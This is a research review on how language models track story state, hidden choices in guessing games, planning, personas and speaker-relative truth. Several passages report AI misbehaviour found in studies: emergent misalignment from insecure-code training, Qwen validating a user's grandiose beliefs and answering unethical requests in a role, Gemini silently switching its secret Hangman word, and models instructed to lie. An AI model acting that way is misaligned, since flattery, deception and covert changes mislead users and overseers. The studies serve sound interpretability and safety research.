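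By contrast, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConWriter*, kept o4-mini as the checker and reported 1.3 errors per 10,000 words for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on five prompts of the same kind. Five stories are too few for a precise comparison, and some of the extra errors the revised judge reported may be false alarms. Still, the scores in the ConStory-Bench table are better for comparing models than for estimating how many contradictions a story contains.

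Longer texts make the problem worse. When Wan and Chen had a judge read complete stories, it reported an average of 3.7 contradictions in stories of 20,000 words and 9.3 in stories of 100,000, only 2.5 times as many in stories five times as long. They concluded that the judge could not list every error in such a long text, so they had it look for errors only in roughly the last 10,000 words, while using the whole story as evidence.

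### Human writers contradict themselves too

Conan Doyle put Dr Watson's war wound in his shoulder in one Sherlock Holmes story and in his leg in another. The published ConStory-Bench scores cover only stories written by models, so they don't measure how often human authors make such mistakes.

Ahuja and colleagues offer a partial comparison of plot holes in human-written stories and in models' versions of them. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for them, with a second step to verify its answers. This method flagged plot holes in 14% of the originals and 27% to 53% of the modern retellings. In another set of fairy tales, it flagged them in 31% of the originals and at least 45% of the summaries. In one original, a dragon falls into a year-long sleep, his brothers wake him, and he chases a prince. A model's summary omits that the brothers wake him, so the dragon gives chase when he should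 still be asleep.

This suggests that the models introduced contradictions, but it is not a fair comparison between writers. A retelling has to move an old plot into a modern world, where a talking horse needs an explanation, and a summary has to leave things out. The published originals may also have benefited from editing or many earlier tellings. The detector judged only about three-quarters of short stories correctly, so many of its reports may be wrong. A better baseline would be people's first drafts from the same prompts, with the same detector and human readers checking both the human and model texts.

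### Stories that unfold over twenty steps

*When Stories Evolve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, August 2026) tested how models cope when someone else keeps changing the course of events, which a complete story doesn't show. It used interactive stories of up to 20 steps. At each step, a fixed procedure chose an action for one character, and the model decided what happened next. Combining 12 models, 42 starting situations and 12 ways of organising the work gave 6,048 planned stories.

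Their consistency score depends on when a story first contradicts itself. Let S(t) be the estimated share of stories with no contradiction by step t. The score is

C = 5 × (S(1) + S(2) + … + S(20)),

so it is 100 if no story ever contradicts itself. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 99.0, the highest score. A model would get that score if, for example, 2% of its stories went wrong at step 11 and the rest never did. The judges' decisions matched human labels about 86% of the time in a sample of 120 stories.

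Short tests would have missed many of the mistakes. In the six strongest recent models, 56% of the first contradictions that appeared within 20 steps came after step 10. Conflicts about time were the most common kind, which could happen if a model remembers two events correctly but doesn't work out how they fit together.

Some of the stories began with scenes from plays such as *Hamlet*. The researchers expected models to slip back into the familiar plot and contradict what had happened in the new version. They found no sign of this. Consistency averaged 83.5 for the plays, compared with 82.1 and 78.1 for the two other kinds of world. Knowing the usual story did not seem to stop the models from following a different one, at least over 20 steps.

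A model can score highly on consistency by letting little happen in its story, so Chen and colleagues scored plot development separately. Among the six strongest models, having separate copies of the model propose actions for the other characters raised the plot score by 14.6 points but lowered the consistency score by 2.7.

### Does a written record help?

In half of the set-ups, the model also kept a written record of the story. After each step, it listed changes to characters, relationships and facts, and a program added them to the record for the next step. The model could still read the entire story. For the six strongest models, the record changed consistency by +0.3 points (95% interval −1.3 to +2.0). For the six Qwen models, it lowered consistency by 5.6 points. It also introduced technical failures that ended some stories early.

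Wan and Chen found a clearer benefit when the earlier text was not in the prompt. Their system writes a novel chapter by chapter and keeps a record of the characters' current states, important past events and unresolved plot threads. It can search or reread earlier chapters, but it doesn't receive them automatically. They compared this record with a summary that the model rewrote after each chapter. The table shows contradictions per 10,000 words.

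| Target length in words | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, record | GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

Part of the advantage came from rereading. For DeepSeek at 20,000 words, removing the record raised the error density from 8.4 to 9.4, and removing the tools for searching, rereading and correcting earlier chapters raised it to 9.8. Without the record, the model looked back 53 times per story instead of 31, but still made more mistakes. The record seems to have supplied information that the model would not otherwise have looked up.

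The *ConWriter* system uses its record to check each scene. Before writing a scene, it lists what must already be true, what must change and what must not happen. It then checks the draft against this list and rewrites sentences that conflict with it. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a minimum length of 3,000 words, errors fell from 1.07 to 0.13 per 10,000 words. The test used only 20 prompts, and the lower rate corresponds to about one reported error in all 20 stories. Removing the record of the changing story raised the rate to 0.75, and removing the checks raised it to 0.68, so the record alone was not enough.

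Together, these results suggest that a strong model can get most of what it needs from the text of a story of moderate length. They don't show whether it updates a picture of the scene as it goes or reconstructs the relevant part for each new sentence, since a written record could be redundant either way. A record that the model writes itself may also omit facts it overlooked in the story. Researchers could test whether a model relies on the record or the text by adding a false entry to the record, such as "Ana still has the key" after she has given it away, and checking which one the next scene matches.

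## Does a model settle facts that it has not written?

A story can depend on a fact that its author has chosen but not yet revealed, such as who stole the key in a mystery. A reader should leave that fact open until the text settles it. The author usually has to decide early, so that the clues point to one person. A language model writing the mystery might also settle the thief's identity early, or it might leave it open until a sentence has to name the thief.

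Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) raised this problem in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, using the game of twenty questions. Someone asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits its answers. If the person regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits them equally well.

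Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the chatbot never chose an object. Many objects fit its answers so far, and each new answer rules some out. They describe the remaining objects as being in superposition, without claiming that the model represents each one, and suggest that a chatbot's character is undetermined in the same way. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns twenty questions into a classroom exercise. It compares the chatbot's play to the physicist John Wheeler's "surprise" version of the game, where nobody picks an object in advance and the questions and answers gradually produce one.

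Regenerating the reply works well as a test if the model writes nothing hidden from the user. The results are harder to interpret if the model reasons privately, because it might choose a piano, lose that reasoning before the next turn and name a violin at the end. A different answer therefore wouldn't show that the model had never chosen. Getting the same object every time is ambiguous too, since the model may favour pianos.

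### Why the answers should add up to one

In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on a simpler game. They asked each model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10. Their script then supplied the model's reply, saying it had thought of one, and asked whether the number was, for example, 4. They asked about each number 200 times, each time in a new conversation.

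Suppose the model really chooses a number x before the question and answers honestly. It then says yes to "Is it 4?" only if x = 4, and the same holds for the other numbers, so

P(yes to 1) + … + P(yes to 10) = P(x = 1) + … + P(x = 10) = 1.

The model may choose different numbers in different conversations, and it may choose some more often than others. The sum is still 1, because it chooses exactly one number in each conversation.

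For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was below 0.05 because they answered no to almost every guess. Huang and colleagues suggest that these models were estimating the probability that a guess was right, and any single guess out of ten is probably wrong. The other six sums ranged from 0.205 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 1.195 for the largest Llama 3.1. Most of the yes answers were for seven, a number that people also tend to pick.

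A sum far from 1 shows that the model is not accurately reporting one number it chose beforehand. A sum of 1 is inconclusive, because a model that answers yes to each question at random a tenth of the time would also produce it. Researchers could instead ask all ten questions in separate copies of the same conversation and require exactly one yes. The random model would still pass about 39% of the time (10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹), so they would have to repeat the test.

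Results from one version of GPT-4o show that a sum near 1 doesn't prove a model has chosen a number. Its sum was 1.085 with ten numbers to choose from, but 2.18 with three and 0.08 with twenty. With two, it answered no to both every time. At a low temperature, a setting that makes a model pick its most probable next token more often, it said yes to seven in 89.5% of trials and rarely to any other number, for a sum of 0.985. A model that settled on seven every time would give much the same results, but so would one that chose nothing and was likely to answer "yes" whenever the question mentioned seven.

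### Staying consistent without a choice

In the second test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. A player who has chosen an object only has to compare it with the elephant, but one who hasn't must find an answer that fits all the earlier ones, which gets harder as they accumulate. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o lasted 75 questions on average and finished 13.5% of its games without a contradiction.

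Huang and colleagues attribute the contradictions mainly to the model not having stored an object, but their control experiment weakens this explanation. They gave GPT-4o the object at every step, along with the correct rankings by size, weight and other properties, and it still finished only 27.5% of its games. A missing object can't explain the failures in the other 72.5%, so the game mostly measures whether a model can make a long series of comparisons without a mistake.

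In the third test, a magic trick, the model is told to think of four numbers, repeat the list so that it has eight, and then follow instructions to move, set aside and remove some of them. Whatever the four numbers were, the last number left should equal the one set aside. Without written reasoning, Llama 3.1 405B got a match in 26.0% of 150 trials, and most of the other models did so in less than 6%. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, got a match in all 150.

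However, R1 may not have chosen its numbers at the start. It could have invented four numbers when the final question came, worked through the steps in its reasoning and reported the result. Some matches may not even have required that. About two-thirds of the correct answers from o1-mini and o4-mini involved the number seven, and a model that answers "seven" to both questions will always produce a match.

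### Hangman in parallel conversations

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) compares answers from copies of a single game of Hangman, in which the host picks a secret word and the player guesses its letters. It also uses a medical exercise in which the model plays a patient with an undisclosed condition and answers questions about symptoms.

After four turns, they copied the conversation several times. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its secret. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular candidate. There were five candidates, including the secret it had revealed, and all of them were meant to fit the game so far. To pass, the model had to confirm the revealed secret and deny the other four. It could fail in four ways:

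- **Leakage.** It gives the secret away before anyone asks for it.
- **Over-confirmation.** It confirms the revealed secret and at least one other candidate.
- **State substitution.** It denies the revealed secret and confirms another candidate.
- **All denial.** It denies every candidate.

The table shows the percentage of 50 games each model passed. The researchers either removed the model's private reasoning after each turn, kept all of it, or replaced it with short private notes that a separate step updated after every reply.

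| Model | Hangman: removed | Hangman: kept | Hangman: notes | Medical: removed | Medical: kept | Medical: notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 94 | 76 | 2 | 66 | 70 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 82 | 98 | 26 | 54 | 96 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4 | 94 | 92 | 12 | 16 | 18 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12 | 98 | 100 | 14 | 82 | 56 |

Private memory helps, even when it is small. The notes usually took fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of the length of the full reasoning. Letting a model decide when to write notes worked less well, and Qwen3 32B then passed 12% of its Hangman games instead of 92%. Memory was not always enough. Qwen3 32B did badly in the medical exercise under every setup, and it tended to reveal the patient's condition.

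Baldelli and colleagues also tested four existing memory systems, which store and retrieve information from a conversation. None passed more than 14% of Hangman games. In the paper's examples, the systems had saved the rules and the player's guesses, but not a secret word, because the word had never appeared in the conversation.

### An impossibility theorem with a gap

Baldelli and colleagues argue that a model without private memory has to fail. Their theorem is about public-only agents, whose replies depend only on the visible conversation. It states that no such agent can guarantee both of these conditions:

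- **Hidden-state consistency.** There is one fixed secret, and every reply is the one that the rules require for it.
- **Public underdetermination.** Until the rules leave only one possible secret, the visible conversation also fits at least one other.

For the proof, let H be the conversation so far and let s and s′ be two secrets that fit it. The player asks a question x that separates them, so the rules require different replies for the two secrets, R(s, H, x) and R(s′, H, x). A public-only agent's reply depends only on H and x, so it has the same probabilities in both cases and can't match both required replies.

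The theorem as stated is false. Its proof assumes that the secret could be either s or s′ while the conversation stays the same, but a model could work out the word "planet" from the opening message, and do so again on every turn. A player who has found the first five letters can't tell whether the word is "planet" or "planes", but in this conversation the model's word is always "planet", so it never has to give the replies that "planes" would require. When the player guesses T, it says yes. This model satisfies both conditions without any private memory.

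The argument does establish the narrower claim that a public-only agent can't track a secret that may vary while the visible conversation stays the same, such as a word that a model picked at random in reasoning that the interface then deleted. An earlier abstract of *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* described a conflict between consistency and secrecy, which is correct if secrecy means hiding the word even from someone with a copy of the model. That person could give the copy the same conversation, ask it about every word in the dictionary and see which one it confirms.

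A model can keep even a random choice without private memory if it hides the choice in the visible text. Shanahan and colleagues had already noted that a chatbot could solve the problem by writing its object in encoded form or in a monologue the user doesn't see.

Training can also store a secret in a model's weights. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models that were each trained on one keyword, which they hint at but never state. Such a model doesn't need notes to keep its keyword between turns, because the keyword is the same in every conversation. If it also answered yes-no questions according to that keyword, it would be a counterexample to the theorem.

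### Do ordinary models work out the same secret every time?

Models mostly do not settle facts that they have not written. A model that always worked out the same secret would pass the Hangman test every time, but without private memory none of the four models passed more than 12% of its games. It made little difference whether the researchers copied the conversation after two, four, six or eight turns. GPT-OSS 120B's pass rate stayed between 8% and 18%.

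The models have strong favourites. In Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B most often revealed "planet" and GPT-OSS 20B most often revealed "python". In the medical exercise, the largest model of each family favoured sarcoidosis. But a favourite works as a secret only if the model uses it to answer the earlier questions. For example, if the model has said the word has no E, the word can't be "planet".

GPT-OSS 120B passed 50% of the medical games with a memory system called Mem0, compared with 26% without it. This result is odd because Mem0 had no diagnosis to store unless the model had leaked it. The model may have a favourite diagnosis that it reached in several copies of the conversation, though the experiment didn't test this explanation.

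Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested newer models more directly. Shkolnikov gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The text was the same each time, so each model's activations at "DONE" were also the same, and any choice that differed between runs could only have arisen later. The models' answers to a later question about the choice were spread across the ten options, which suggests that they had not settled on the same option every time.

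When the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. They were almost as consistent when they sampled an option and the researcher then added it to the conversation. These models could evidently keep to a choice once it was in the text. Being told to choose secretly did not by itself make them settle on an option, but the script had written "DONE" for them, which left no room for private reasoning.

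Shkolnikov uses the result to criticise a study by Yifan Luo and others, who had interrupted a similar game at several points to ask for the secret. The answers changed, and Luo's group concluded that the model's belief about the secret had drifted. Shkolnikov reproduced the changes when the model had no established choice, but they almost disappeared when it had one. The answers can change even if the model had no earlier belief, because each new question can shift what it is most likely to name.

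The same problem affects research on lying, because a model that denies having picked seven has lied only if it did pick seven. *Lying to Win* (2026) deals with this by making the model write its selected object in a separate field on every turn, so the researchers can compare its answers with a stated choice.

### Planning a rhyme

Models sometimes settle on a word before they write it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept.

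Suppressing the "rabbit" feature changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. When the researchers inserted a different word as the plan in a sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. But they found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Even in this couplet, the model had two candidate words for the rhyme rather than one.

*What's the plan?* (2026) divides planning into forward planning, in which the model represents its goal early, and backward planning, in which it chooses intermediate words that lead to it. It reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that probes could read information about the rhyme much better at the line break than at the first word of the new line. In Gemma 3, this difference in accuracy grew from 0.11 for the 1-billion-parameter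 model to 0.38 for the 27-billion-parameter model.

The evidence for backward planning is weaker. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), researchers changed the features for a rhyme in Qwen3, and the larger models ended their lines with the new rhyme. When the researchers then gave each model the words it had written before the new rhyme, without changing its features, it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so those words had done little to prepare for the new one. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts something as a plan only if it affects both the planned word and the words before it. Some models met this standard in simple cases, such as when a representation of "accountant" made them write "an" instead of "a". On couplets, even large models seldom planned far ahead.

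### Settling an answer before stating it

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured when a model's preference for an answer becomes stable. They asked the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 questions such as whether the sum of four numbers was even. It had to write five lines, with the verdict at the end of the last one. Before each token of the response, they computed

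δ = log P(yes) − log P(no),

where P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities that the model would give to the two verdicts if it had to state one at that point. They counted the model as committed once δ favoured its eventual answer with about 88% confidence or more and never switched sides before the verdict.

On average, this happened 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict appeared. In a version designed to make the start of the answer easier to identify, the lead was shorter but still positive. On a harder comparison task, the model was right only 84.4% of the time, and it sometimes committed early to a wrong answer. δ therefore measures the answer the model is going to give, whether or not that answer is true. Changing the activations could shift δ, but did not reliably change the answer the model wrote.

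These results are consistent with the failures in the guessing games. The four numbers determine whether their sum is even, and "grab it" leaves only a few good rhymes, but an instruction to think of a number gives no reason to prefer one over another. A person can pick one arbitrarily, whereas a transformer with fixed weights normally makes a random choice only when it selects a token. If every token is part of a scripted reply, the model can't use that step to pick a number.

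### What lasts from one turn to the next

A plan persists after a turn ends. Later text does not change earlier activations, so if a user interrupted the couplet after the line break, the model could still use "rabbit" on the next turn. But a chat interface can remove the model's private reasoning. Any choice the model made by writing a token there is then lost, unless the visible text contains it or leads the model to make it again.

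Baldelli and colleagues recorded an apparent example of this on 25 November 2025. They asked Gemini 3 to host a game of Hangman, and according to the summary of its private reasoning, it had chosen "GALAXY". When they asked whether the word contained an A, the next summary gave the word as "JUNGLE", and Gemini answered that there was no A. ChatGPT, using GPT-5.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also played along, but replied when questioned that they had no word written down. These two replies are weak evidence, because the question invited them and a model's account of its own workings may be wrong.

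Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since then, and these single conversations don't show whether their current products keep private reasoning between turns. A user could test this by asking for the secret several times from the same point in one game, then repeating the test in new games with identical visible text. If the answers agree within each game but differ between games, the model must be using something that the user can't see. If the answers are the same in every game, the model may just tend to give that answer.

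Gemini also offered to print a hash of its word, a code that anyone can compute from the word but can't easily reverse. The player could then check at the end that the word hadn't changed. The hash would not help the model remember the word, because the model couldn't easily reverse it either. A simple cipher that the model could decode would work better for that.

A mystery written over several turns could have the same problem. The model might decide in its private reasoning that the gardener stole the key, and mention mud on the floor in the first chapter as a clue. If the interface then deletes the reasoning, the model can still read about the mud but not whom it was meant to implicate. It could make the cook the thief in the last chapter without contradicting anything in the text, and a test that only counts contradictions would miss the change.

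## Is the speaker part of the situation that the model represents?

In a mystery, a narrator who calls the gardener "that wretched man" will probably blame him for the mud on the floor, so a reader who infers the narrator's opinions can better predict the next line. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that language models benefit from the same kind of inference. People with their own beliefs and goals wrote most of the text that models learn from. A model never observes those beliefs, but they influence how each document continues, so inferring them from the text so far helps the model predict the rest.

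Andreas claims that models predicting text sometimes form partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the text's author and of the people it mentions, and that these representations affect what the models write. Researchers can test both claims with probes and causal interventions, just as they can test whether a model represents the contents of a box.

As an illustration, Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article contains ten statements by one author but doesn't mention the author's type. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles. A linear probe of its activations at the fifth token identified the author's type 98% of the time. No reader could do much better if the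 two sets are equally large and don't overlap, because a type O author will sometimes choose the first five statements from the same set. When Andreas started the network from the average activations for type A articles, 89% of its output was type A and the rest was type O.

The network as a whole has no consistent opinions, since one article may contradict the next. Andreas therefore argues that the beliefs in such a model belong only to the authors it represents in a given text. Larger models' answers also depend on who the author seems to be. On questions that attract many false answers online, a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%. A prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. Neither prompt contained any information about the questions.

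On this view, the speaker is one more entity in the situation. From "I put the key in my pocket," a reader learns where the key is and that the speaker knows where it is. For this reason, Andreas counts the earlier probes of beakers and text adventures as evidence about beliefs. But the narrator in those texts is always right, so the probes can't distinguish what is true from what the narrator believes. Testing whether a model represents the two separately requires a speaker who is mistaken, lying or playing a part.

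A chat has at least two speakers, the user and the Assistant. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) compares the Assistant to a character in a novel that the model is writing. A speaker's character can affect everything they say, whereas a detail such as the location of a key matters in only a few sentences of a story.

### How a model represents a trait

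In 2025, Runjin Chen and others introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that their method needs only a description of the trait in words. The model answers questions under some prompts that tell it to show the trait and others that tell it to suppress the trait. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations h:

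v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without the trait).

To steer the model, researchers add αv to its activations as it writes. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. Researchers can also monitor the trait by measuring how far the activations point along v, without changing them.

Training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that persona vectors predicted and controlled the personality changes this narrow training produced. Adding the relevant vector caused misalignment, and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment. Narrow training may have such broad effects because moving the whole model along an existing "evil" direction reduces the training error more efficiently than teaching it one bad habit.

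Models acquire these directions early. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors from early in OLMo 3's training could still steer the finished 7-billion-parameter assistant. The size of the effect is also fairly predictable. In *PERSONA* (2026), a model's scores on a personality questionnaire rose roughly in proportion to α for most traits.

A persona vector represents a trait rather than a person. It resembles a schema in this way, since the same impatience vector could apply to Peter, his professor or the Assistant. To represent a particular speaker, a model also has to bind the trait to that speaker and keep track of what the speaker knows.

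### The Assistant among other characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the Assistant's place among other characters. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles and answer the same 240 questions in each, using five prompts per role. For each role, they averaged the activations over the answers in which the model had taken on the role. These averages differed most along a dimension that ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The default Assistant lay almost at the professional end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average activations minus the average for the other roles.

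Steering away from the Assistant made the models take on roles more completely. When told it was a debugger, Qwen normally still gave its own name. With some steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

The axis is also present in base models. Lu and colleagues ran the base version of Gemma on text that the post-trained version had written, and found nearly the same main dimensions. They also used the axis to steer two base models as they continued phrases such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant, the models described more therapists and consultants, and fewer people with a religious purpose. Post-training therefore seems to have built the Assistant largely from helpful human characters that the base model could already represent.

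To see whether the models stayed in character, the researchers simulated 100 conversations in each of four areas. Another model played the user, and each conversation had up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. In one such discussion, Qwen encouraged a user's belief that they were pioneering a new kind of mind, even though the user's family was worried about them.

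The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends more on the latest message than on its previous position. But they didn't measure how much knowing the previous position improves the prediction, and a user's latest message reflects the conversation that led to it. A better test would send the same message after different conversations.

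One of their examples suggests that a role can fade while its description remains in the transcript. A user told Qwen to be a broker of inside information, and its activations moved far from the Assistant's usual range. The activations returned to that range as the user asked for ordinary explanations. In half of its attempts, Qwen then refused to help obtain a fake passport, although it had consistently answered earlier unethical requests.

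A position far from the Assistant end may still belong to the same character, since people also speak differently when they comfort a friend than when they fix a program. But the position does affect behaviour. When the researchers kept the activations from dropping below a level typical of the Assistant, harmful answers fell by nearly 60% on prompts that used a role to elicit them, with no loss of performance on the benchmarks they tested.

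### Drift in longer conversations

Persona drift is a model's departure from its assigned or default character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Kenneth Li and others that found significant drift within eight rounds when Llama 2 70B talked to itself. One proposed cause, according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), is attention decay, in which the prompt that assigned the role competes with more and more text as the conversation grows.

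Two 2026 studies found most of the drift near the start, whereas one would expect it to build up gradually if that explanation were complete. *Don't Ask* (2026) probed eight models for states such as wellbeing and interest over ten turns. The wellbeing score fell by 0.63 standard deviations from the first turn to the tenth, but by only 0.17 from the second turn to the tenth.

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used records of real coding sessions to study much longer conversations. They copied the context at different points and added an unrelated question, such as what the model's favourite programming language was. For comparison, they asked the same question after an equal length of meaningless filler. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the usual Assistant. In a session of 1,242 user turns, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower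 after the coding than after the filler. For example, a reply after the coding might name Python when the model's usual reply would be that it had no preferences.

The question was the same in both cases, so the latest message can't be the only influence on how a model presents itself. Across 57 sessions, the difference was present at the first checkpoint and shrank slightly afterwards. Sessions in shuffled order and sessions about unrelated work had similar effects. The models therefore seem to have picked up a manner of speaking from the kind of text that came before, rather than a character shaped by particular events. Their answers about who they were hardly changed.

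The size of this drift is uncertain, because even its average direction differed across the five families of judge model. Newer models varied widely when scored by the main judge. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points, Claude Fable 5.1 by less, and GPT-6 hardly at all.

### When the facts change with the conversation

Speakers also have beliefs, and a conversation can change which ones a model expresses. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model's representation of the facts changes too. They paired yes-no questions with each possible answer and gave them to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They trained a linear probe on the activations at "Yes" or "No" to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

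For a question q, let a⁺ be the correct answer, a⁻ the incorrect one and φ the probe's score. The factuality margin for a set of questions is the sum of

φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)

over all of them. A positive margin means that the probe favours the correct answers overall, and a negative margin means that it favours the incorrect ones.

The first version of the probe failed when Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was opposite day and gave it two examples of reversed answers. The margin became negative even for basic science questions. The probe may have detected the answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the true one. The researchers therefore trained a second probe on both ordinary and opposite-day questions, so that it had to find a direction that followed the facts in both.

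They used this probe on two conversations that Gemma had not produced but that they replayed as though it had. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. General questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, kept a positive margin throughout. For questions about the topic of the conversation, the margin reversed. Gemma's accuracy when it answered the questions changed in a similar way:

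| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The chakras conversation is the clearer case, because the correct answers about a model's consciousness are open to dispute. It also affected questions about the model's identity, such as whether it is a large language model, much more than questions about general facts.

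The reversal was similar when Gemma wrote its own replies to nearly the same user messages. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Stories had a much weaker effect than the conversations. The margin hardly changed after a user asked for science fiction and received a story about a civilisation inside the sun. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma changed it somewhat more.

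### True for the speaker, or a broken probe?

These results may mean that the direction represents what is true for the current speaker. Othello-GPT's "mine" and "yours" similarly depend on whose turn it is. In the argument, the claim that the model is conscious would be true for one speaker and false for the other. General facts would stay the same because both speakers accept them. Stories would have less effect because someone who tells a story doesn't normally believe it.

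The other reading is that the probe has stopped measuring factuality. In a long conversation, the direction might track whichever answer fits the preceding text. Training the probe on opposite-day questions makes one version of this explanation less likely but leaves others open. Lampinen and colleagues think the model is more likely to be role-playing than changing its beliefs, and they warn against assuming that a direction always means the same thing. In their main experiments, they read the activations after the answer had appeared, so the results can't show that the model used those activations to choose the answer. In a separate test, they steered the model's activations before it answered questions about chakras. The same change pushed the model towards "yes" when there was no prior conversation and towards "no" when there was one.

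If the model represents what is true for the speaker, it should also reason from the speaker's beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play 15 historical characters, including Darwin. They tested the models with false statements that the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible ether. Prompting alone made Llama 3.3 70B identify as the character every time, but it hardly changed the model's representation of truth.

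They also trained versions of the model. The table shows how far false statements moved on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. It also shows how often the model defended these statements when challenged and used them in further reasoning.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift towards true | Claims defended | Claims used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
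| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| More thorough character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that caused emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row concerns different statements, such as denials of historical atrocities, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a model can evidently speak as Darwin without treating Darwin's mistaken claims as true.

This seems to conflict with the reversals in Gemma. Sturgeon and colleagues placed the statements in the user's turn, where Darwin isn't speaking, but they got similar results with the statements in the model's own turn, so placement doesn't seem to explain the conflict. An instruction to play Darwin may work more like a story, because the pretence is obvious, whereas the replayed conversations presented the claims as the model's own. This explanation is tentative, because the two studies also used different models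 and probes.

A model can represent the usual answer first and adapt it to the speaker afterwards. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) told an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to lie about simple facts. The direction that separated true statements from false ones was almost the same in the earlier layers as when the model was honest, but it rotated in later layers until it pointed nearly the opposite way. The researchers also replaced the output of a few attention heads in an honest run with their average output from lying runs. This moved both the answer and the direction towards lying, though the rotation itself may not cause the lie.

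A similar rotation appeared when the model had to say whether an object was to the left or right from another person's viewpoint. A model may therefore adapt a fact to a speaker much as it adapts a location to an observer. In Gemma, the reversal instead appeared as soon as the probe could read factuality, about a third of the way through the layers. If the difference doesn't come from the probes, a conversation may affect how a model represents a claim at an earlier layer than an instruction to lie does.

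### Is the speaker more stable than the key?

Emotions allow the closest comparison with objects. Sofroniew and colleagues found directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by averaging its activations over stories about characters who felt each one. They then gave the model texts in which two people felt different emotions. When the text referred to the first person again, that person's emotion became active in the later layers, while the other emotion stayed weak. The model had bound each emotion to a person and retrieved it when the text mentioned that person again, much as it retrieves characters' beliefs.

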